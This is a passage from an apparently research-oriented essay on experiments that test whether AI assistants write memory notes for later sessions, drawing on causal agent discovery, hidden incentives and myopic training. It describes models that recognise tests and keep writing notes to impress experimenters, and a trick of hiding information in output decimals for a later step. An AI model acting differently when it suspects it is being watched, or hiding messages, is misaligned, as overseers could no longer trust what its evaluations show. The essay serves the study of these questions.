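| Forward-looking | present payoff, loading, reader's response, later success | present payoff, later success | decision |

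Whether the writer is present-focused or forward-looking, the note is a decision and the writer counts as an agent. Finding only that an assistant adapts its notes to its circumstances therefore doesn't show that it writes for later sessions. The evidence for a goal that spans sessions is a terminal edge from an event in a later session.

The writer may want a later effect other than success. An assistant that wanted the reader to act in a particular way, whether or not the task succeeded, would keep responding to $c$ even at $g = 0$, and its terminal edge would come from the later action. An assistant that only wanted its text to appear in later sessions would respond to $r$ even when readers ignored the text. Both could leave the same notes as the forward-looking writer as long as readers normally followed good advice and succeeded.

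A terminal edge also doesn't show whether the agent wants a variable to be higher or lower. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) imagine one agent that wants as many bicycles as possible and another that wants as few as possible. They represent each agent's utility as a function of the number of bicycles, so the two can value the same variable differently. Similarly, an assistant that wanted later sessions to fail would have a terminal edge from later success, as would one that wanted them to succeed, so the experimenter would have to look at which way the assistant's notes changed.

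Instructions can produce any of these patterns. An assistant that follows a standing order to record every recommendation looks like the habitual writer. One that intelligently follows an order to record whatever will help later sessions looks like the forward-looking writer. The procedure identifies what the writing is for, but not how the assistant came to have that aim.

The requirement that the response disappear when the note has no effects is also a useful control for language models, because a model may react to how the experimenter describes a situation, as GPT-4 did when it refused to translate the explosives instructions. To check for this, the experimenter can have a later session load a standard text with probability $r$ whatever the assistant writes, make the note irrelevant to the present session too, and tell the assistant all of this. If the assistant still writes more when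 $r$ is high, it is responding to something other than the consequences of its note, such as a hint about what the developer wants.

Kenton and colleagues also give a reverse algorithm, which derives the arrows between mechanisms from a hypothesis about an agent's decisions and goals. It adds a hypothetical cause to each variable and checks whether knowing that cause could help predict the agent's utility, given the decision and what the agent saw. Once we know what the note contains, knowing an extra cause of the loaded text doesn't help predict the present payoff, so the graph for a present-focused writer should have no arrow from the loading mechanism to the writing mechanism. It may help predict later success, so the graph for a forward-looking writer should have that arrow. An experimenter can write down these predictions before collecting any data.

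### The five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. In plain words:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, which contains at least one of each and is separate from every other agent's group. A decision connects to a utility by affecting it.
2. Every agent knows about each mechanism intervention and responds with the best available policy in every situation.
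3. If two policies are equally good, the agent always chooses between them in the same way, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal edges running into them.
5. The experimenter can impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its causes.

The freedom to impose any relationship is useful because extreme conditions can reveal a weak aim that realistic ones would miss, provided the assistant believes those conditions hold. The proof sets up a world in which the utility copies the decision, and then reverses the relationship. For memory, copying would mean that every later session loads the recommendation, always follows it, and succeeds if and only if it does so. If later success counts for a fraction $w$ of present success and writing reduces present utility by 0.1, the assistant should write whenever $w$ is above 0.1. In the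 original example at $r = 0.6$, it would write only if $w$ was above one third.

Ensuring that an agent responds optimally is harder. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in a grid world where it had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked its goal. The agent succeeded every time, but goal-like objects with no function also influenced its behaviour. The paper conjectures that the agent had learned associations in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, and did not consistently suppress them in favour of the task it was given.

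If an agent still went to wherever the key was after the key had stopped opening anything, it would appear, by the test for terminal edges, to want the key for its own sake. Similarly, an assistant that had learned to associate being read with being useful might keep responding to $r$ after readers had begun to ignore its notes. The control with the standard text would catch some of these cases, because a mere association would probably persist under that control.

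Training on a single goal can encourage such habits. *EVOKE* (2026) points out that if each situation comes with only one goal, a policy can fit its training data by linking familiar situations to habitual actions. Its method for training language-model agents keeps the situation fixed, swaps the goal and trains the model to rank the available actions under each goal. This resembles changing what counts as later success while leaving the loading and the reader unchanged. A writer trained on only one kind of later task might not respond to such a change, even if its notes had always been good for that task.

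Policies also often tie in practice. When the note makes no difference, an assistant that samples its text at random may write it in some runs and not in others. The experimenter then has to compare frequencies over many runs, and a small difference could be noise.

If the experimenter only wants to find decisions and can accept some false positives, weaker conditions are enough. The graph must include the utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and the included variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

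### One agent or two

The requirement that each agent has its own group of utilities fails if two agents want the same thing. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it can only infer from the human's choices. The experiments recover the arrows between mechanisms correctly. But because the human and the robot benefit from the same outcome, terminal edges connect both agents' decisions to the same utility, and the final step assigns all the decisions to one agent.

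In the memory example, the reader may also choose its action to succeed. Terminal edges then run from later success to both the writer's and the reader's policies, and the procedure treats the two as one agent. This could be correct if the same model pursues one goal across two sessions. But two unrelated models that both pursue success in the later task would give the same graph, so the graph alone cannot be used to tell one persistent agent from two cooperating ones.

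Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might help to tell agents apart. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own policies contain no loop. This probably wouldn't help with memory. An assistant that forgets everything between sessions except its notes can have a loop, because the best way to write notes and the best way to read them depend on each other. Two cooperating models can have the same loop, so the loop doesn't show whether there is one agent or two. This ambiguity matters little to a developer who only needs to know whether the notes are for later sessions, since the terminal edge from later success to the writer's policy is present in both cases.

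Leave-one-out discovery is harder to apply when the writer and the reader share weights, the learned parameters that determine what a neural network does. The method requires the experimenter to change one mechanism while holding the reader's policy fixed, but retraining a model that both writes and reads changes its reading along with its writing.

Suppose an assistant wants readers to follow its recommendations but doesn't care whether the recommendations succeed. The experimenter changes the environment so that following the recommendation does harm, and retrains the model. The model learns to ignore the recommendation when reading, so it no longer has a reason to write it and the notes stop. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the assistant had been writing for the sake of later success. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by saving a frozen copy of the model before the change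 and using it as the reader throughout. The frozen reader would keep following the recommendation, so this assistant would keep writing it.

Jørgensen and colleagues point out that different notions of rationality may matter when AI agents interact with copies of themselves or can see each other's parameters. Standard best-response reasoning, in which each policy is optimal with the others held fixed, may describe such agents poorly. An assistant that knows it will also read what it writes to memory might reason about writing and reading together, and freezing the reader would remove the conditions under which it does this.

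The requirement that decisions affect their own agent's utilities also excludes cases where only the agent's policy affects them. Suppose developers give more computing time to assistants that are known to keep good notes. An assistant's policy of writing good notes then affects how much time it gets, because the developers adapt to the policy, but no particular note does. In a similar example from Kenton and colleagues, the procedure wrongly labels the decision as a chance variable. Jørgensen and colleagues define *first mover rationality* for agents that choose while expecting others to adapt to them, which would suit such an assistant.

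### Goals that work through another mechanism

Everitt and colleagues argued that a content recommender has no incentive to change its users' opinions if its reward depends on predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this conclusion depends on how developers obtained the model that predicts clicks. If they trained it on past data about users, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the data, and therefore the model and the rule for computing the reward. The mechanised graph then has an arrow from the mechanism of the user's changed opinion to the mechanism of the reward, and another from the mechanism of the reward to the recommender's policy. The policy adapts to how recommendations influence people, although the ordinary graph does not show this.

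A developer could make the same mistake with memory. Suppose the developer rewards the assistant only with a score given as soon as it writes each note, by a model that predicts how useful the note will be. The score is a present payoff, and no path leads to it from later success. But if the developer trained the scoring model on records of earlier sessions, the score depends on what made notes useful in those sessions. With the scoring model held fixed, the assistant would respond only to its present payoff and look like the present-focused writer. Yet whenever the developer updated the scoring model, the assistant's notes would follow changes in what helps later sessions.

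Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust an incentive analysis based on the ordinary graph only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. An experimenter could change what makes the assistant's notes useful, once with the scoring model fixed and once with it retrained on new sessions. If the assistant's writing changes only after the retraining, the later goal affects the writing through the scoring model.

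The same thing happens in actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions to maximise the critic's predictions of reward, and the critic adjusts its predictions to match the actual reward. If the critic is held fixed, the actor doesn't respond to changes in how its actions affect the world. Yet the system as a whole learns to get reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a simpler graph, which treats the whole system as one agent that maximises reward, is also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues proved this for a one-step version. They count a simpler model as a valid abstraction if intervening on the detailed system and then simplifying the result gives the same outcome as the matching intervention on the simpler model. In their abstraction of the actor-critic system, the combined agent's policy is the best response to the reward.

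So an assistant that is focused on the present can still form a forward-looking agent together with the system that trains it. The same paper also proves that, under some technical conditions, if none of the component policies responds to any other mechanism, no combination of them can be an agent except in a trivial sense. Under those conditions, components that each write to memory out of fixed habit cannot together form an agent that writes for the sake of later sessions.

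Jørgensen and colleagues illustrated the approach with a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries, who voted on how much each country should pollute. They tested whether treating each country as a single agent would predict how pollution changed when they altered the citizens' preferences. Under median voting, the single-agent model had an average error of 0.142, compared with 1.248 for a baseline that predicted no change. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did slightly worse than the baseline, with an error of 5.077 compared with 4.645. The simulation contained no language models, but the method would suit an AI system that writes notes for later sessions. An experimenter could change what the later sessions need and see how well a model that treats the writer and readers as one agent with one goal predicts the notes.

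### When the model leaves out the goal

Whether a variable looks like a goal also depends on what else is in the graph. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines the thermometer, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. If the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is its goal. If the graph leaves out the reading, the thermometer appears to be the goal. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer appears to be a decision. Kenton and colleagues consider each description reasonable for its own set of variables.

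With memory, an incomplete graph can make a harmless aim look sinister. Suppose the experimenter records what later sessions do but not whether they succeed. The forward-looking writer still responds to how readers use its text. Since the graph has no link from the later action to anything further downstream, the experimenter has nothing to cut, and the arrow counts as terminal. The assistant's goal then seems to be controlling what later sessions do. If the graph included later success, the experimenter could set $g$ to zero and find that the assistant stopped responding to how readers use its text.

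*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for its own score of how well a goal predicts a policy. If a decision can affect a target only through some set of intermediate variables, the policy scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. In the running example, the note affects later success only through the later action, so an assistant that wanted later success should also score high for the later action.

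The causal chain also continues past the last variable in any graph. For example, the assistant may value later success only because it leads to a good rating. A terminal edge from later success therefore shows that the goal is either later success or something that follows from it. Each further effect added to the graph as a variable allows another test.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this kind of uncertainty is general. A mouse that seems to want cheese may want that particular piece or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly criticises models that describe agents from the outside, including Kenton and colleagues' model.

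An experiment on notes leaves the same ambiguity, because later success could mean success in the next session, in every session on the project, or in any session that loads the note. The experimenter can test these alternatives by varying them separately, but can't test every description of the goal. A terminal edge still supports a prediction about what the assistant will do if the tested link changes, and that prediction holds however finely one describes the goal.

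### Is the choice of mechanism variables arbitrary?

MacDermott and colleagues object that *Discovering Agents* doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is and goes there. They argue that this has the same causal structure as the mouse on the ice, except that none of its variables are labelled as mechanisms. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only in the labelled version.

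The objection applies to a language model with fixed parameters. Suppose the experimenter states the value of $r$ in the prompt, and the model writes whenever the stated value is above 0.2. If we describe the prompt as a change to the loading mechanism, the writing policy adapts to that change. If we treat the prompt as ordinary information, the policy is the fixed rule "write if the stated value is above 0.2", and nothing adapts. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, but only the first contains an agent.

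The repeated task partly resolves this ambiguity, because it separates the two kinds of intervention by whether the change comes before or after the policy has settled. An experimenter can remove most of it by stating when the assistant's policy counts as settled. For a developer, it often makes little difference whether the model alone is called an agent. It matters more whether the model's notes depend on their later effects, and on either description the assistant writes when it believes that a later session is likely to load the note, and doesn't write otherwise.

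MacDermott and colleagues' other criticisms are harder to answer. The procedure sorts systems into agents and non-agents, but real systems pursue goals to different degrees. An assistant that writes 52% of the time at $r = 0.6$ and 50% of the time at $r = 0.1$ would get the same arrow as one that always writes at $r = 0.6$ and never writes at $r = 0.1$, if both differences were real. MacDermott and colleagues also call the algorithm theoretical rather than practical, whereas their own method gives a graded score and is straightforward to implement. The experiments seem feasible for a graph of five variables whose later session runs in software, but they would require much more computation for a realistic system with dozens of variables.

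MacDermott and colleagues concede, however, that their own score describes only the conditions in which they observe the system. A goal may predict behaviour well in those conditions because it happens to coincide with the system's real goal, then fail in conditions where the two differ. They suggest that studying how behaviour changes under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish real goals from spurious ones.

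## Letting the system adapt: retraining it, telling it or letting it learn

Changing what happens to a note reveals nothing about why an assistant writes it unless the assistant can respond to the change. If an experimenter sets $r$ to zero without the assistant's knowledge, an assistant that writes entirely for later sessions will keep writing, just as one that writes out of habit will. Repeating this hidden change many times does not make it a mechanism intervention.

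Kenton and colleagues treat a frozen policy, whose training has ended, the same way as their thermostat. It generally will not adapt to a changed environment, although training in that environment would have produced a different policy. They suggest that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to inform people about a change because one can explain it in words, and the same is true of a language model. A model with a memory can also learn about a change over several sessions while its parameters stay the same. An experimenter can therefore retrain an assistant, tell it about the change, or let it find out for itself.

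These methods can give different answers for the same assistant. An assistant with a fixed habit of writing notes may ignore a message that $r$ is now zero, but write less after retraining. Another may understand the message and stop writing, even though retraining it at $r = 0$ and at $r = 0.6$ would produce the same notes because the training reward covers only the present session.

### A dilemma against one's later self

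Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test of whether a training process teaches a system to give up reward now for reward later. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. In their version, a learner plays against its own choice in the previous round.

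| Choice in the previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the reward by 1/2 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Writing a recommendation similarly lowers the reward by 0.1 now and raises the expected later reward by $0.5r$.

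The training was supposed to make the learners short-sighted, because it credited each choice only with the reward from the same round. A learner passed the test if it mostly defected. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if acting on it would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and experience. Otherwise it is *hidden*. They contrast this with work by Everitt and colleagues, which identifies which incentives are present. In the dilemma, the incentive to cooperate is always present, and the test shows whether a given training method reveals it.

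Learners that used REINFORCE, a standard method that makes rewarded choices more likely, almost always passed. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement. The rewards were the same, and each learner still ignored later rewards when it updated itself.

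Part of the explanation is that selection between learners can work over a longer period than the learners' own updates. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the population with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over one or more rounds. Cooperation appeared only when this layer added up reward from more than one round.

However, population-based training also produced cooperation when it selected learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector tends to earn −1/2. Selection on the current reward therefore favours cooperators, even though cooperating lowers that reward.

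They showed that the correlation could be enough by itself with Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a running estimate of the reward for each choice and usually makes the choice with the higher estimate. The learner gave no weight to future rewards, and there was no selection between learners. In 10 of 30 runs, it still came to cooperate most of the time. These failures happened only when the previous choice was initially set to "cooperate" and the learner started with one invented memory of defecting after a defection. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The result shows that this kind of failure is possible, but 10 in 30 is not an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

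Persistent memory can create the same correlation. Suppose that when one session writes a recommendation, the next loads it with probability $r$. A session succeeds with probability 0.8 if it loads a recommendation and 0.3 if it doesn't, but writing one itself lowers that probability by 0.1. At $r = 0.6$, an assistant that always writes succeeds in 50% of its sessions and one that never writes succeeds in 30%, even though writing makes success less likely in the session that does it. A developer who trained several assistants separately and kept the one with the best current results would select the one that always writes, even if training gave no reward for later sessions.

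A retraining experiment tests the whole process that produces the assistant, including how developers choose between versions. If developers normally choose versions by their monthly results and the experimenter leaves that step out, the retrained assistant may not try to influence later sessions, even though the real one would.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again. Their method, *context swapping*, gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves all the learners to a different copy after every round. The reward that a learner's cooperation produces in the next round then goes to the learner that takes its place. In the dilemma, this reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where up to 20% of choices were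 still cooperative. With Q-learning, no run ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

Swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender. The recommender was scored on predicting clicks, but showing an article also increased a user's interest in its topic and affected how likely users of that type were to return. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. It increased these changes only among recommenders with an accuracy above about 60%, and reduced them among weaker ones. A weak model's pass on this kind of test may therefore be poor evidence about a stronger model trained in the same way.

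An experimenter could test whether an assistant's notes depend on benefits to its own later sessions by swapping memories during training. Each assistant would get its own memory back in one condition and another assistant's memory in the other. If the assistants learned to write fewer notes when memories were swapped, the benefit to their own later sessions must have helped to sustain the writing. The assistants need separate parameters, because if one set of parameters learns from every session, swapping memories between copies still returns the benefit to the same model.

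### Features computed for later use

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, studied a similar question inside a language model. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it computes internal features that later positions can read. Some of these features are useful later. Training may have shaped the earlier computation to help the later one, which Wu and colleagues call *pre-caching*, or the features that best help with the current token may happen to help with later tokens, which they call *breadcrumbs*. This distinction closely matches the one between incentive-driven and incidental influence.

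In ordinary training, errors at later positions also adjust the computation at earlier ones. Wu and colleagues compared this with *myopic training*, which blocks that signal, so each position's error adjusts only the computation at that position. A model trained this way can leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. The difference in performance between the two kinds of training, the *myopia gap*, therefore measures how much pre-caching contributes.

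They first built a task in which preparation should matter. At position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to predict

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to copy its current input. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the ten previous inputs, which are hard to compute all at once. It does much better if it has already computed $\sin(10x_n)$ at each position, even though that value doesn't help with the prediction there. The table gives the prediction error divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

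| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little or no better than always answering zero. Wu and colleagues also found the sine of the current input inside the ordinary model after the first of its two layers, before any later position could have used it. At $p = 0.01$, the chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. Ordinary training still produced a low error, presumably because computing a sine in advance interfered little with the model's other computations. A writer may similarly keep notes that later sessions rarely load, if keeping them takes almost no resources.

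The results for natural language were different. Myopic training did little harm to GPT-2, a small language model, which suggests that its useful features were mostly breadcrumbs. The harm was not negligible for Pythia 2.8B, a larger model. *How LLMs Are and Are Not Myopic*, a post on an online forum, describes informal experiments with similar results. Myopic training did very little harm to a model with 117 million parameters, and the harm increased in models of up to 1.5 billion. The post gives no figures, and its author warns against treating the runs as strong evidence. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the extent of planning depends on the task. In one task, a model's internal computation mainly concerned the next few tokens, while in another it also held considerable information about much later tokens.

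The same comparison would work for memory. An experimenter could train two writers in the same way, except that only one is also rewarded for how well later sessions go. If later sessions did equally well with either writer's notes, the notes that help the present session would also be the ones that help later, and there would be no need to suppose that the writer rewarded for later sessions aims at anything beyond helping the present one.

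Wu and colleagues point out that a small gap is weak evidence of whether a specific model pre-caches, since a model may do so even when it could do just as well without. They define a second measure, which is how much the model could improve its current predictions by changing only its current computation, with its past computation held fixed. For an assistant, this would be how much present success it could gain by writing differently, with its existing notes left as they are. If it could gain 0.1 by leaving out a recommendation, it is giving up that much present success for something else.

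### Preparing for the future without steering it

A model may prepare for later text without tending to influence it. *How LLMs Are and Are Not Myopic* explains why training on human writing should produce such a model. The training text already exists, so the model's predictions cannot change it. The model benefits from anticipating the next paragraph, but it gains nothing by predicting a word that would make that paragraph easier to predict. The post calls this *consequence-blindness*.

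A comment on the post gives an example that closely resembles a memory write. One part of a model has to output the tenth number in the Fibonacci series, where each number is the sum of the two before it, and a second part has to output the eleventh. The first part could write 55.0000000000034 instead of 55, using the decimals to pass on the ninth number, 34, so that the second part would only need to add 55 and 34. Training on existing text would not teach this, because the second part reads the correct text, "55", whatever the first part wrote, and the extra decimals count as an error. Reinforcement learning could teach it if the second part read the first part's real output and the first part were also rewarded for the second part's answer.

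An assistant with a memory fits the second description if its developer trains it on the results of later sessions. It may partly fit even without this. The post's argument assumes that the training text is independent of the model, which is less true when developers train new models on text, possibly including notes, that earlier models wrote or influenced.

### Writers trained on later results

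Before relying on a null result, an experimenter needs to know that the test can detect a writer that does aim at later sessions. Several recent training methods could supply such a positive control. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), a model stores information in memory sessions and later answers questions in other sessions. Writing $v$ for the signal that the storage commands were valid and $o_j$ for the outcome of the $j$-th of $M$ question sessions, the reward for a memory session is

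$$R = 0.5\,v + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} o_j$$

The second term depends entirely on later sessions. However, all the model's actions in a memory session get the same credit for later outcomes, so training also rewards useless notes written alongside useful ones. This makes the method a good control for testing whether the model's writing in a session as a whole is meant to affect later results, but a weaker one for testing any single note.

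*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) describes a more precise method that assigns credit for outcomes to particular writes. It trains only the writer and keeps the reader fixed, because otherwise better answers could come from better reading. According to the same paper, an earlier system, Memory-R1, has this problem because it trains the model that answers questions as well as the one that manages the memory. Mem-α also keeps the reader fixed, and *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes it as learning what to write so that later tasks succeed. But part of Mem-α's reward comes from another language model that judges the content of the memory (*Mem-α*, 2025), so its writer is also trained to write what that model rates highly.

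Methods that reward the memory itself are useful for comparison. *DeltaMem* (2026) argues that later tasks may not fully measure how well the writer has done, because they do not always cover every entry in a memory. It instead scores each update with a form of edit distance, which measures how far apart two versions of the memory are. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) uses a trained model to score the quality of each memory action. In the running example's terms, both scores are present payoffs.

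The two kinds of writer should respond differently to retraining with all loading switched off. A writer rewarded as in *Learning to Remember* would get the same average outcome whatever it stored, so even a small penalty for storage should teach it to store less. A writer rewarded as in DeltaMem would receive the same reward as before, and should keep writing unless the penalty outweighed its score. If both responded the same way, the experimenter should suspect a flaw in the experiment. The penalty is necessary because otherwise storing a note would not affect the first writer's reward, and retraining would not discourage it. Hy-Memory already includes a penalty for memory growth.

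These writers may still be poor positive controls for an experiment that tells the system whether later sessions will follow. A writer trained only at $r = 0.6$ has learned to produce notes that help later sessions, but not to check whether there will be any. To train a control that does respond to such a message, the developer could vary $r$ during training, state its value at the start of each session, and reward present and later success equally. The best policy would then be to write only when the stated value was above 0.2.

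### Telling a trained model

An experiment that changes only what the assistant believes tests the policy it already has. *Testing for Consequence-Blindness in LLMs Using the HI-ADS Unit Test*, a November 2023 forum post by a co-author of the dilemma experiments, discusses how to apply their test to language models. The post is a proposal and contains no results. It notes that the original test evaluates learning algorithms, not finished models. A new REINFORCE learner gets its goal from the rewards, but a language model is already trained, so the experimenter has to communicate the goal somehow.

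The post considers describing the game in the prompt, or fine-tuning the model with reinforcement learning that rewards only the current round. Fine-tuning is a short period of additional training, so it is a form of retraining. If the prompt tells the model to earn as much as possible over the whole game, a model that cooperates is following its instructions. Cooperation would be more surprising if the prompt told the model to maximise its reward in the current round.

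Even then, the model might only be imitating people. The human writing it was trained on contains many examples of players who cooperate and colleagues who leave each other helpful notes. A commenter on the post called this a central obstacle, since nobody can reliably separate a model's own behaviour from its simulation of somebody else. In reply, the author suggested testing models on material far from their training data, such as a carefully chosen invented language, where simple imitation would not help.

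Another check is to change the payoffs. If cooperating added 0.25 to the next reward instead of 1, it would no longer make up for the 0.5 it takes away, so it would lower the total reward over the whole game. A model that cares about its total reward should then defect, while one that associates the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation might keep cooperating. The experimenter should also describe the game neutrally. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the phrasing of the task could lead models to act on presumptions about it, even when they reasoned before choosing.

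Imitation can also be sensitive to consequences, because people usually stop leaving notes that nobody reads. An assistant that imitates a considerate colleague would therefore stop writing when told that $r$ is zero, as the forward-looking writer would. A developer who wants to predict the assistant's notes in ordinary work may not need to distinguish the two. The difference matters more in situations that no human author has described, because an imitator has nothing to copy there.

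An experimenter can quickly change a statement in the prompt and can give different statements to copies of the same model. But the assistant may take the statement as a hint about what the developer wants, as with GPT-4 and the explosives instructions.

The experimenter can avoid that by fine-tuning the model on documents that describe the changed world, such as manuals, support tickets and release notes that mention in passing that the system erases the memory every night. The prompt then needn't mention memory. The documents should not describe how anyone responds to the erasure. If they include developers who have stopped writing notes, the model may learn to stop too, without reasoning about consequences. Because the fine-tuning could also change the model in unrelated ways, a second copy needs the same amount of training on matching documents in which the memory works normally.

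Fine-tuning on documents changes the model's parameters, but it isn't a substitute for retraining on rewards, because the documents give the model information about $r$ without rewarding any particular way of writing. If the model's writing changed in response, that would show that the policy already used such information, or could use it once it was available.

### Checking that the model believes it

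An assistant that half-believes the experimenter may reasonably ignore a true statement. Suppose it thinks that $r$ is 0.6, the experimenter says that it is 0.1, and the assistant gives this statement a probability $q$ of being true. Its average estimate of the loading probability is then

$$0.1q + 0.6(1 - q) = 0.6 - 0.5q$$

Writing is worthwhile as long as this is above 0.2, which means $q$ is below 0.8. So an assistant that was 75% sure of the statement should keep writing, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it writes out of habit.

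If writing lowers present success by more, the assistant doesn't have to believe the statement as strongly for the test to work. With a reduction of 0.25 instead of 0.1, writing is still worthwhile at $r = 0.6$, where the expected benefit is 0.3, but not once the assistant's estimate of $r$ falls below 0.5. An assistant that gave the statement more than a 20% chance of being true should then stop writing. The experimenter could also claim that $r$ is zero. With the original reduction of 0.1, the assistant would have to be only about 67% sure of this to stop, although it might find such an extreme claim harder to believe.

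Asking the assistant whether its notes will survive is a weak check, because the assistant can repeat what the prompt said without relying on it. A better check is to see whether the assistant's belief about its notes affects something other than note-taking. For example, if a user asks the assistant to remember a deadline for next week and the assistant believes that its memory will be erased, it should warn the user or put the deadline in a calendar. This serves the same purpose as checking whether a rat still eats the pellets. The experimenter should run this check on separate copies of the model, so that it doesn't influence the notes.

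The check should also cover beliefs that the experimenter did not mean to change. An assistant told that its memory will be erased might conclude that the project is ending, or that the developer was unhappy with earlier notes. Either belief could stop it from writing, even if it had never written for the sake of later sessions.

A model that answers correctly may still fail to apply what it knows while writing. One way to test for this is to include notes that the assistant has a clear reason to adapt, such as notes for which its instructions explicitly depend on whether anyone will load them. If it fails to adapt even those, its failure to adapt the others is weak evidence about what they were for.

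### Models that recognise a test

The consequence-blindness post also raises the worry that a model may recognise the test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A model that suspects a test has good reason to doubt what the prompt says about its memory, since the scenario may be made up. It may also expect the experimenter to read its notes. If so, it may keep writing to make a good impression even when told that no later session will load the notes.

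Suppose an assistant writes for later sessions, but recognises the test in 40% of runs and always writes when it does. Telling it that $r$ is zero would then reduce its writing from 100% of runs to 40% instead of to zero, a smaller but still clear effect. Recognition is a bigger problem if it is more common in one condition than the other. If the unusual statement that nobody will read the notes makes the assistant suspicious, but the ordinary statement does not, that suspicion may cause part of any difference in its notes. Giving both groups equally specific statements should help, as should asking copies of the model afterwards whether they thought it was a test and comparing the two groups' answers.

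Artificial material may also reveal to a model that it is being tested. *How LLMs Are and Are Not Myopic* suggests that larger models often notice that they are generating text rather than continuing a human document, because generated text gradually departs from what people write. Commenters on the post doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration, and the supporting evidence in the discussion was anecdotal. Still, the possibility is a reason to fill a test memory with notes from real sessions of the same assistant rather than notes the experimenter invents.

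### Finding out through experience

The remaining method is to change $r$ permanently without telling the assistant, then let it run for many sessions. This is close to the mouse's repeated task, in which Kenton and colleagues would measure the policy only once it has stopped changing. A language model's parameters don't change between sessions, so anything it learns has to be in its memory. The method therefore tests the model and its memory as one system.

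This causes a problem when $r$ is zero. If no session ever loads anything, the assistant can never learn that notes from earlier sessions went unread. When it finds its memory empty, it cannot tell whether the memory was erased or this is the first session, so it could go on writing for later sessions forever. The experimenter has to give it another way to find out, for instance by erasing only recommendations and keeping a dated list of what the assistant has stored.

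With such a list, an ideal learner would need little evidence. Suppose it knows that $r$ is either 0.6 or 0.1, thinks both equally likely, and sees two separate notes fail to load. Each failure is $0.9/0.4 = 2.25$ times as likely at $r = 0.1$, so it should now be about 84% sure that $r$ is 0.1, which is more than the 80% it needs to stop writing. If it had started out only 5% sure that $r$ was 0.1, it would need six failures. Real models may take much longer, so slow learning could look like habit in an experiment of only a few sessions.

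An assistant that has stopped writing also gets no further evidence about $r$. If the experimenter restored the loading, the assistant would have no way to notice and would still write nothing. If an experiment switched loading off and then on again for the same assistant, this sensible response would look like a permanent loss of interest. Using separate assistants for the two conditions avoids this.

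### When a better rule does not change the writing

A system can also learn what to store without changing what it stores. In *AdaMem*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied a system that keeps a written rule about what each user contact wants it to remember. One step revises the rules weekly from feedback, and another applies them when extracting facts from new conversations. The model's parameters never change. The comparison system, Mem0, extracts and stores facts without such rules.

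The benchmark has five artificial stories, each lasting ten weeks. In every story, the assistant talks with six recurring characters who discuss overlapping topics but want it to remember different things. A manager may care about final decisions, for example, while an engineer cares about technical conclusions and key numbers. Each week has ten conversations and ten questions about facts that the characters wanted the assistant to remember. After a wrong answer, the assistant always receives the correct one. With explicit feedback, it is also told what the character wants it to remember, while with implicit feedback it has to work this out from the questions and corrections.

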